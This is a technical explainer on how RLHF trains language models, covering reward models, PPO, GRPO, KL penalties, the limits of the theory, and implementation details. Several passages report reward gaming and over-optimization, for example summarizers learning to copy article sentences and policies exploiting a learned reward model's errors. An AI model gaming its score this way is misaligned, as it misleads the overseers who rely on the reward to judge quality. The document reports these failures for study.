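# From Reinforcement Learning Theory to a Usable Language Model: The Engineering of RLHF

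## How reinforcement learning is applied to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Pretraining sets the probabilities by having the model predict text from the internet, which makes it good at continuing documents but not necessarily at answering requests. To improve its answers, RLHF has people compare responses, trains a second model to predict their judgements as a numerical score, and uses an algorithm to adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

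Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a language model with 774 million parameters, which learned to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. Later work usually follows the three steps OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Next, contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses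 that the reward model scored highly. This step used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

### One prompt through the loop

That last step is a loop, which a single prompt can illustrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model responses. A user asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the user preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source because political positions change. In PRISM two different models wrote these responses, but here we assume that one model produced both during training.

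The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Each response it produces during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The policy generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, among them the two answers about the president.
2. The reward model takes in the prompt and a response and returns one number, say 1.5 for the Ramaphosa answer and −0.5 for the Zuma answer.
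3. The training software subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually scores on this prompt. If the baseline is the average of the two scores, 0.5, the answers come out at +1 and −1. These differences are the advantages.
4. An optimizer changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens of the Ramaphosa answer become more probable and those of the Zuma answer less.

The changed policy then generates responses to the next batch. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually stays in memory so that the software can measure how far the policy has drifted from it. DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, for 10,400 such steps, each on 512 responses (16 for each of 32 questions).

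### The reward model's loss

People find it hard to grade text consistently on an absolute scale, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed in early experiments, so they compare responses instead. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

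Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, in this case over the collected comparisons. With scores of 1.5 and −0.5 the difference is 2, the predicted probability that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Had the reward model scored the two the other way round, the loss would be 2.13. A ranking of several responses breaks up into pairs: the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

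The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

### The objective

The policy should score well without wandering off. Written out, that is expected reward minus $\beta$ times a divergence:

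$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the collection of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy samples the response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when policy and reference model agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. (The objective has an exact optimum on paper, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, but finding it would mean summing over every possible response.)

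In practice each response carries its own share of the penalty, so its effective reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long response. If the policy gives each of 300 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the reference model does, the whole response is about two million times more probable. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 14.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 1.46, which almost cancels a reward of 1.5.

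Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are reliable. In their style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. Nobody can compute that sum. But the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns its gradient into an average over responses that the policy samples itself:

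$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in the space of weights that makes response $y$ more probable. The bracket in front of it is the advantage $A$, the effective reward minus the baseline $b(x)$. Its size determines how large the step is, and its sign determines whether the step makes $y$ more or less probable. Since $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, the update applies to every token.

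Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. Suppose the arbitrary zero point had put the two answers' scores at 5.5 and 3.5. Without a baseline, both scores are positive, so sampling the worse answer, "Jacob Zuma", would make it more probable. The better answer would be favored only over many samples, because its higher score would raise its probability faster.

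Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with the multiplier fixed at 1 and the responses taken from a curated dataset (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). In reinforcement learning, the responses come from the policy itself and the multiplier can be negative, so the policy can also learn from its bad responses.

### PPO

The formula above holds for responses sampled from the current weights. To save time, engineers often generate a large batch and take several updates from it. In *DeepSeek-R1* the policy generates 8,192 responses at once and the software splits them into 16 batches, one update each. From the second update on, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. The importance ratio corrects for this, token by token:

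$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the response, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the response. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a different model from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ because the software refreshes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with every new batch of rollouts.

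Large ratios make for destructive updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping, in work on simulated robots and Atari games. Their method, PPO, maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\; \bar\rho_t A_t)\big]$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ as long as that lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise the nearer of these two limits. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token whose probability has gone from 0.20 to 0.25, a ratio of 1.25. If its advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.25 and 1.20. The minimum is the clipped one, which is flat, so the token contributes no gradient: it has risen far enough for this batch. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.25 and −1.20, the minimum is the unclipped one, and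 the update pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore stops only those moves that have already gone far enough in the right direction. Mistakes stay correctable.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value function $V$, another network, often as large as the policy, that predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished response. The basic quantity is the change in that prediction from one token to the next:

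$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$. The reward $r_t$ contains only the token's KL penalty, except at the last token, where it also includes the reward model's score. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage depends on what happened later in the response rather than on the next prediction alone. If the predicted reward falls from 0.5 to −0.4 when the policy produces "Jacob", $\delta_t$ is about −0.9 at that token, which places the negative signal close to the error.

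### GRPO

A value function costs memory, and it is hard to train when the only score comes at the end. For those reasons *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which drops the value function and compares rollouts within their group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

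where std is the standard deviation. Every token of rollout $i$ gets the same advantage. The rewards 1.5 and −0.5 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In a group of two they are always +1 and −1, however large or small the gap, unless the rewards are equal; then there is nothing to learn from the comparison. With four rollouts of which one is correct, scored 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct one gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each.

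The rest is PPO's clipped term, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group, with the KL penalty as a separate item:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\Big], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big(c_{i,t} - \beta\, d_{i,t}\big)$$

$T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $c_{i,t}$ is the minimum from PPO's formula, computed for token $t$ of that response with $A_i$ as the advantage. The term $d_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token, estimates the divergence. It is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

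### How this differs from other reinforcement learning

In the textbook setting, an agent starts by acting at random. After each action, the environment changes and returns a reward, and the agent acts again, perhaps thousands of times in an episode. The reward is part of the environment, and the designer takes it as given.

Little of the standard structure of reinforcement learning carries over to language models, as Lambert explains in *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The policy starts out with valuable abilities that training can destroy, so the penalty for drifting matters more than it would for a robot that starts out unable to walk. The reward comes from a trained model, whose errors the policy can learn to exploit. A response does not normally determine the next prompt, so the whole response can be treated as a single action with a single reward, a one-step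 problem that reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit. PPO's value function instead treats each token as an action. Both views describe the same training run, and in both the score normally arrives only after the final token. Tasks with many turns, such as operating a computer, bring back some of the standard structure.

### Human judgement and automatic checks

Some tasks need no reward model because software can check the output, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running a program against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, called training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used it as a final stage after preference tuning. R1-Zero was trained only with automatic checks, and its reward was the sum of a score for correctness and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer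 inside the required tags.

The choice of algorithm does not determine the reward. GRPO is now closely associated with verifiable rewards, but *DeepSeekMath* introduced it with a learned reward model, on mathematics. The two kinds of reward can be wrong in different ways. A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything its labelers compared. A checker is reliable about what it checks but does not measure anything else, such as whether anyone can follow the argument. The choice of algorithm and reward also affects how many models a run holds in memory. PPO with a learned reward needs four: policy, reference, reward and value. GRPO removes the value model, and a verifiable reward removes the reward model. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, many teams that train on verifiable rewards also switch off the KL penalty, which removes the reference model and leaves only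 the policy.

Products need both checked and learned rewards. R1, the successor to R1-Zero, trained on checked answers for reasoning and on learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The feedback in "human feedback" no longer always comes from humans. Another language model judged the 66,000 pairs of responses used to train R1's helpfulness reward.

### What counts as a usable model

These equations measure only reward and drift. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, honest and harmless, meaning that it should solve the user's task, avoid fabrication, and cause no injury. Honesty and harmlessness were hard to measure. Measuring honesty would require comparing a statement with what the model believes, so the team checked whether statements were true instead. For harmlessness, the team first asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too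 much speculation about later use. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

A usable model is helpful, harmless and honest. It also writes readable text, ends its responses, and doesn't game its score, but reinforcement learning can easily break these last three conditions. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which its reward did not penalize. A response ends when the policy samples an end marker. If it never does, the software cuts the text off at a maximum length, possibly before the answer. An example of gaming comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose summarization models learned from human comparisons to copy whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred the results even to human-written summaries, perhaps because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. Engineers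 call it over-optimization when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

### The choices left open

The formulas fix the form of an update. An engineer still has to decide, roughly in this order:

- which model to start from, how much supervised fine-tuning to give it, and which comparisons to fit the reward model to;
- how to scale rewards into advantages, and how much weight each token of a long response carries;
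- how to combine several rewards, such as correctness, format and safety, and how to find their side effects;
- how far the policy may drift. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 with a learned reward and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), with a rule-based checker, leaves the penalty out;
- which prompts to use, how many rollouts to draw for each (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and how to avoid entropy collapse, a loss of variety that leaves a group with nothing to compare;
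- what to do with off-policy data, meaning rollouts from a distribution other than the current policy's. Older weights are one source. Another is engine mismatch, where the sampling software and the training software compute different probabilities from the same weights. The clipping range belongs here too: Schulman and colleagues suggested an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, and R1's first reinforcement learning stage used 10, which lets a ratio reach 11;
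- which complete recipe to adopt, given that published recipes differ in many of these settings at once;
- what to monitor during the run, when to stop it, and whether to release the model that comes out.

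## What the theory proves and which of its assumptions fail in practice

The theory of RLHF rests mostly on four results: a formula for the best possible policy, a proof that the gradient estimate is correct on average, a limit on how much worse an update can make the policy, and rates at which errors shrink with more data. Each result assumes conditions that real training runs only partly meet.

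### The best policy on paper

Take one prompt $x$ and let $q$ be any probability distribution over responses to it. With $q$ as the policy, the objective $J(q)$ is the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the distribution that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

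where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the proof, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective and write out the divergence. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The divergence is zero when $q$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. A real network cannot represent every distribution, but the last equation still holds for those it can represent. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy in any restricted set is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$. RLHF therefore trains the policy to approximate a target distribution that nobody can sample from directly.

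Suppose the reference model answers "Jacob Zuma" 90 percent of the time and gives the Ramaphosa answer otherwise, and the two answers score −0.5 and 1.5 respectively, as before. The optimal policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 45 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 86 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the Zuma answer is about one in 54 million.

When the reward is an automatic check that returns 1 or 0, the $\beta$ needed to reach a given success rate depends only on the reference model's success rate. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90 percent correct takes a $\beta$ of 0.228 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, and 0.455 if it is right half the time. The same calculation applies to each prompt within a run. A $\beta$ of 0.228 raises the success rate on a prompt from 10 percent to 90 percent, but from 0.1 percent to only 7.5 percent.

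Solving the formula for the reward gives a response's score in terms of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the unknown $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Liu and colleagues derive this way, can therefore fit a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### A gradient that is right on average

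The policy gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches equals the true gradient of the objective. This requires that the rollouts come from the current policy, that the software knows their probabilities exactly, and that the baseline does not depend on the response it is subtracted from. GRPO's baseline bends the last condition slightly, because the group's average includes the rollout's own reward. For a group of 16 this shrinks the expected gradient to 15/16 of its true size and leaves its direction alone. (Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger change, which the section on scaling rewards takes up.)

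A gradient estimate that is correct on average can still be poor for a single update. If the policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 85 percent of groups of 16 sampled answers contain no correct one and so provide no gradient from the reward. The remaining groups make up for this only over many batches.

### What the trust region guarantees

When PPO reuses a batch for several updates, an exact correction for the change in the policy would weight each response by the product of its tokens' importance ratios, which swings wildly over thousands of tokens. PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), correct each token separately instead. The quantity they increase is, up to a constant and the choice of baseline,

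$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t - 1)\Big]$$

Its gradient matches that of the expected reward only at the policy that produced the data. Further away, the two can part. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the difference for responses of up to $T$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[R] \;\ge\; L - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

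Here $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward. $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities at any point in any response. This distance is roughly how much probability the update moved from some tokens to others. If $L$ exceeds the penalty, the update must have improved the policy. This is called the trust-region argument because the policy is certain to improve as long as it stays in a small region around the one that sampled the data.

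For language models the region is extremely small, because changing one token alters the context of every later one and the penalty grows with the square of the response length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound then allows an error of 1,677. Their own bounds reduce this to between 4.1 and 8.2, but also assume that the divergence over whole responses is small. Expected reward can change by at most 1, so even these bounds do not rule out that the update made the policy worse. For the classical bound to fall to 0.01, the divergence at each token would have to stay below one billionth.

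PPO does not enforce the trust region. As Qi and colleagues explain, the total variation distance is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over all the tokens the policy could sample, but clipping uses only the ratio for the sampled token. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, though the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 loses 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is within a clipping limit of 0.2.

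Clipping also has no effect on the first update for each batch, because all ratios equal 1 at that point. The size of that update depends on the learning rate and the gradient. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) reports that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit when PPO was used to train a simulated humanoid to walk. The average KL divergence still stayed small, so something besides the clipping rule was helping to restrain the policy.

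### Learning from limited data

Sample-size theorems concern how well a policy trained on some prompts performs on new ones. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier analyses estimate how accurately comparisons determine the reward model and then insert the estimate into the formula for $\pi^*$. This treats the reinforcement learning step as exact.

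Li, Yi and colleagues analyze the training step and prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. For a policy trained by stochastic gradient ascent, they add a term that shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps. Halving that term takes 256 times as many steps, although this is an upper bound and actual training may do much better.

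These rates depend on strong assumptions. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and training uses the true reward, so there is no error from a learned reward model. The policy has exactly the form of $\pi^*$, with only the weights to learn. The prompts must also cover the features well enough that, as the number of prompts grows, the part of a new response's features outside the range seen in training shrinks towards zero.

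The analysis without full coverage assumes that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so $d$-dimensional features allow at most $d$ responses. If the features are a model's final hidden state, as in many reward models, Llama 7B fails this condition because it has 4,096 dimensions and its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows more one-token responses than that.

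### Where the assumptions fail

All of these results take the reward as given. If the reward model overrates a response by 1, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies that response's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Optimization therefore makes overrated responses much more likely, which causes over-optimization.

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Suppose 60 percent of them prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. The fitted scores then differ by 0.41. If the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives A 98 percent of the time, so the minority's answer almost disappears even without any optimizer error.

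The data also come from the wrong distribution. Comparisons determine only how the score changes along the directions in which the compared responses differ. If annotators saw only pairs of English answers, the data don't determine how a change of language should affect the score, so the scores have no basis once the policy begins to mix languages. Likewise, the $n^{-1/2}$ rate applies to new prompts drawn from the same source as the training prompts, but the prompts that users send to a released model need not come from that source.

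The assumption of exact probabilities fails even when the sampling and training software use identical weights. Qi and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open language model, with the same weights in both. The importance ratio should have been 1 for every token, but it varied strongly for improbable ones. Because of this engine mismatch, even the first update from a fresh batch is slightly off-policy.

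The last assumption is that gradient steps lead to the optimum. In the linear setting of Li, Yi and colleagues, all points where the gradient of the training objective is zero are equally good, so it does not matter which one the optimizer reaches. A neural network's objective is non-convex and has no such guarantee, so the final model can depend on the path training takes.

### When many policies have a perfect score

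With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that produces only correct responses has an expected reward of 1. Without a KL penalty, the objective therefore does not distinguish between a policy that always gives the same correct solution and one that gives all the correct solutions the reference model can produce, in their original proportions. Which of the two training favors depends on the optimizer's path, including its starting point and which responses happen to be sampled.

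The difference matters because a policy with only one approach gains nothing from a second attempt. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, sometimes below the starting model's.

In theory, a KL penalty breaks the tie between perfectly correct policies by favoring the one closest to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches this policy, called the filtered model, which is the reference model with all wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. For $p = 0.1$ that is only about 2.3, so perfect accuracy does not in itself require a large drift from the reference model.

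When a network cannot match the filtered model exactly, training has to select among imperfect policies, and a small $\beta$ favors narrow ones. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them correct. A broad policy is right 93 percent of the time, keeps the correct responses in the filtered model's proportions, and has a divergence of 0.44 from the reference model. A narrow policy is right 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one response, and its divergence is 1.22. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the narrow policy's five extra points of accuracy outweigh its greater divergence.

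Dymetman also trained a tiny model on three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. The checker accepted a sequence if its first and last tokens matched, which 9 of the 27 sequences satisfy. The policy based each token only on the one before it, so the last token could not depend directly on the first. The gradients were exact, without sampling noise. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97 percent on one of them.

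Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the restricted network and correctly notes that policies of the same kind can lie much closer to the filtered model. But the one that covers the filtered model best is correct only 39 percent of the time, barely above the reference model's 35, so this network has to lose either variety or accuracy. The restriction cannot explain the final narrowing from three sequences to one, however. The network can also represent a policy that draws the first token in the reference model's proportions for those three sequences and then copies it twice, which is always correct too. This policy diverges less from the reference model than a policy with one sequence, so its objective is higher at every $\beta$, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

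Another of Dymetman's runs supports this reading. The network could represent the filtered model, but training at a small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ reduced the collapse substantially. Dymetman offers the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for full-size models.

### How much the implementation decides

Before language models, researchers had measured how much a result depends on details outside the published algorithm. They worked with simulated robots and small networks trained from scratch. The simulator computed the rewards, so the researchers did not have to model human judgement or check answers.

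Engstrom and colleagues listed nine changes that the standard PPO code contained and the comparison code for TRPO lacked. Among them were scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time, and a special way of setting the initial weights. The team then trained both algorithms with and without such changes, tuning each version and using at least 80 agents per estimate. They also tried PPO with the changes but no clipping. The average rewards were:

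| Task | TRPO, plain | TRPO, with changes | PPO, plain | PPO, with changes | PPO, with changes, no clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 | 831 |

The changes helped both algorithms on every task, usually more than switching algorithms did. On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes beat PPO.

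Engstrom and colleagues also conclude that clipping is unnecessary for good performance, but on Walker2d the version without clipping fell clearly short of full PPO. This happened even though they searched over the code-level changes when tuning that version and used a standard set for full PPO. The version without clipping also had best policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than PPO's. Smaller steps also limit how far the policy drifts, so the experiment replaced clipping with another limit on drift.

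That helps reconcile the result with a larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, in which Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied more than 50 choices across five tasks and trained over 250,000 agents. They drew settings at random within groups of related choices and compared how well the good configurations performed. PPO's loss beat the alternatives on four of the five tasks. The losses that didn't keep the policy near the one that sampled the data did worst, so the algorithm did matter.

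Yet some rarely mentioned details mattered as much. Initializing the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66 percent. Normalizing the value function was crucial on two tasks but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Clipping the value function, one of the nine changes on Engstrom and colleagues' list, hurt performance at every threshold tested.

Results also depend on chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO ten times on one task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). One split cannot show how often this happens, but many papers of the time compared algorithms on five runs or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also ran three existing implementations of TRPO with the same settings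 on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, and got scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

Advice from one codebase may not hold in another. Henderson and colleagues found that networks usually did best with ReLU, a common activation function, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found that ReLU did worst of the activation functions they tried.

We can infer little about language models from the sizes of these effects, because a pretrained policy has no random last layer to shrink and GRPO has no value function to normalize. But differences in results are still hard to attribute to the algorithm. If two teams report different results with "PPO" and "GRPO", their setups also differed in ways those names don't cover.

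### How well the outcome is understood

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes engineering as far ahead of understanding. RLHF raises three separate questions: whether the optimizer reaches its objective, whether the objective is the right one, and whether anyone can predict the outcome. One version of the survey's view, that we understand the algorithms well but not how to make a well-behaved model, conflates these questions.

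The claim overstates how reliably the algorithms reach their objective. Their formulas are simple, but PPO's clipping does not enforce the trust region that justifies it, and training can miss an optimum that the network is able to represent, even with exact gradients. Theory has also been most useful on this problem. Practitioners had noticed that PPO clips rare but important tokens, and some had raised the upper clipping limit to compensate. Qi and colleagues traced the problem to estimating the policy's change from a single token, and replaced PPO's ratio test with a direct estimate of how much probability had moved. On competition mathematics with automatically checked answers, their method trained more stably than GRPO baselines and scored higher. Theory also helped with the loss of variety in responses. Dymetman, a member of the team, reports that Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) trained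 towards the filtered model with measures of divergence that penalize it for missing correct responses, and retained more variety. In both cases engineers met the failure before theory explained it, but the explanation pointed to a specific repair.

These theorems do not establish whether the objective is the right one. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should represent average preferences, those of a subgroup, or those of each user. More data cannot settle this, because each choice defines a different quantity to estimate. Verifiable rewards avoid disagreement among annotators, but they can still be incomplete. R1-Zero mixed languages because its reward left out language consistency, not because optimization failed.

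Engineers can predict some results of RLHF training. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that raising a policy's accuracy on a prompt from 10 to 90 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 1.76 from the reference model, so an engineer who measures a smaller value has found a bug or a sampling error. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate is less useful for planning because its constants depend on features that nobody can list for a real model. Compute-scaling curves, which are fitted to measurements rather than derived from theory, can forecast how the score will rise, but not changes that the score doesn't measure, such as a shift in language or tone.

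## Preparing the starting model and the reward model

A reinforcement learning run requires two models trained beforehand, one that the policy starts from and one that scores its responses. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) gave an unusually complete account of preparing both in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt a summarization system that OpenAI had described in 2020, released the code and models, and documented more than 20 details that affect the result.

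### A summarizer rebuilt in the open

The task is to summarize posts from Reddit, a discussion site where users often label short summaries "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Summaries are short, and common faults such as missing points or invented facts are easy to spot. The team started with open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, trained a copy of it as a reward model on 92,858 human comparisons, and then ran PPO on a million sampled summaries with $\beta = 0.05$. They repeated the whole sequence with four random seeds. All three stages used the same learning rate, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately.

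GPT-3.5 then chose between each model's summary and the human-written one, shown in random order. It chose the best 6.9B model's summary nearly 80 percent of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. Part of the gain comes from length, because PPO made the summaries longer and longer summaries won more often. But PPO's summaries beat those of the fine-tuned model at every length, so length does not explain all of it. The 80 percent is a language model's verdict, and people might have chosen differently. (Two of the 1B runs over-optimized and won less than 20 percent of the time; the section on drift returns to them.)

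### Learning to stop

Training software processes texts in batches. The texts in a batch must be the same length, so the software extends the shorter ones with a padding token, which it excludes from the loss. GPT-2 has no padding token because it was pretrained on texts joined end to end. Programmers commonly use the end-of-text token as padding instead, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code. The loss then excludes the real end-of-text tokens too, so the model never learns to produce one and keeps writing after the summary until the software cuts it off. Huang and colleagues added a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

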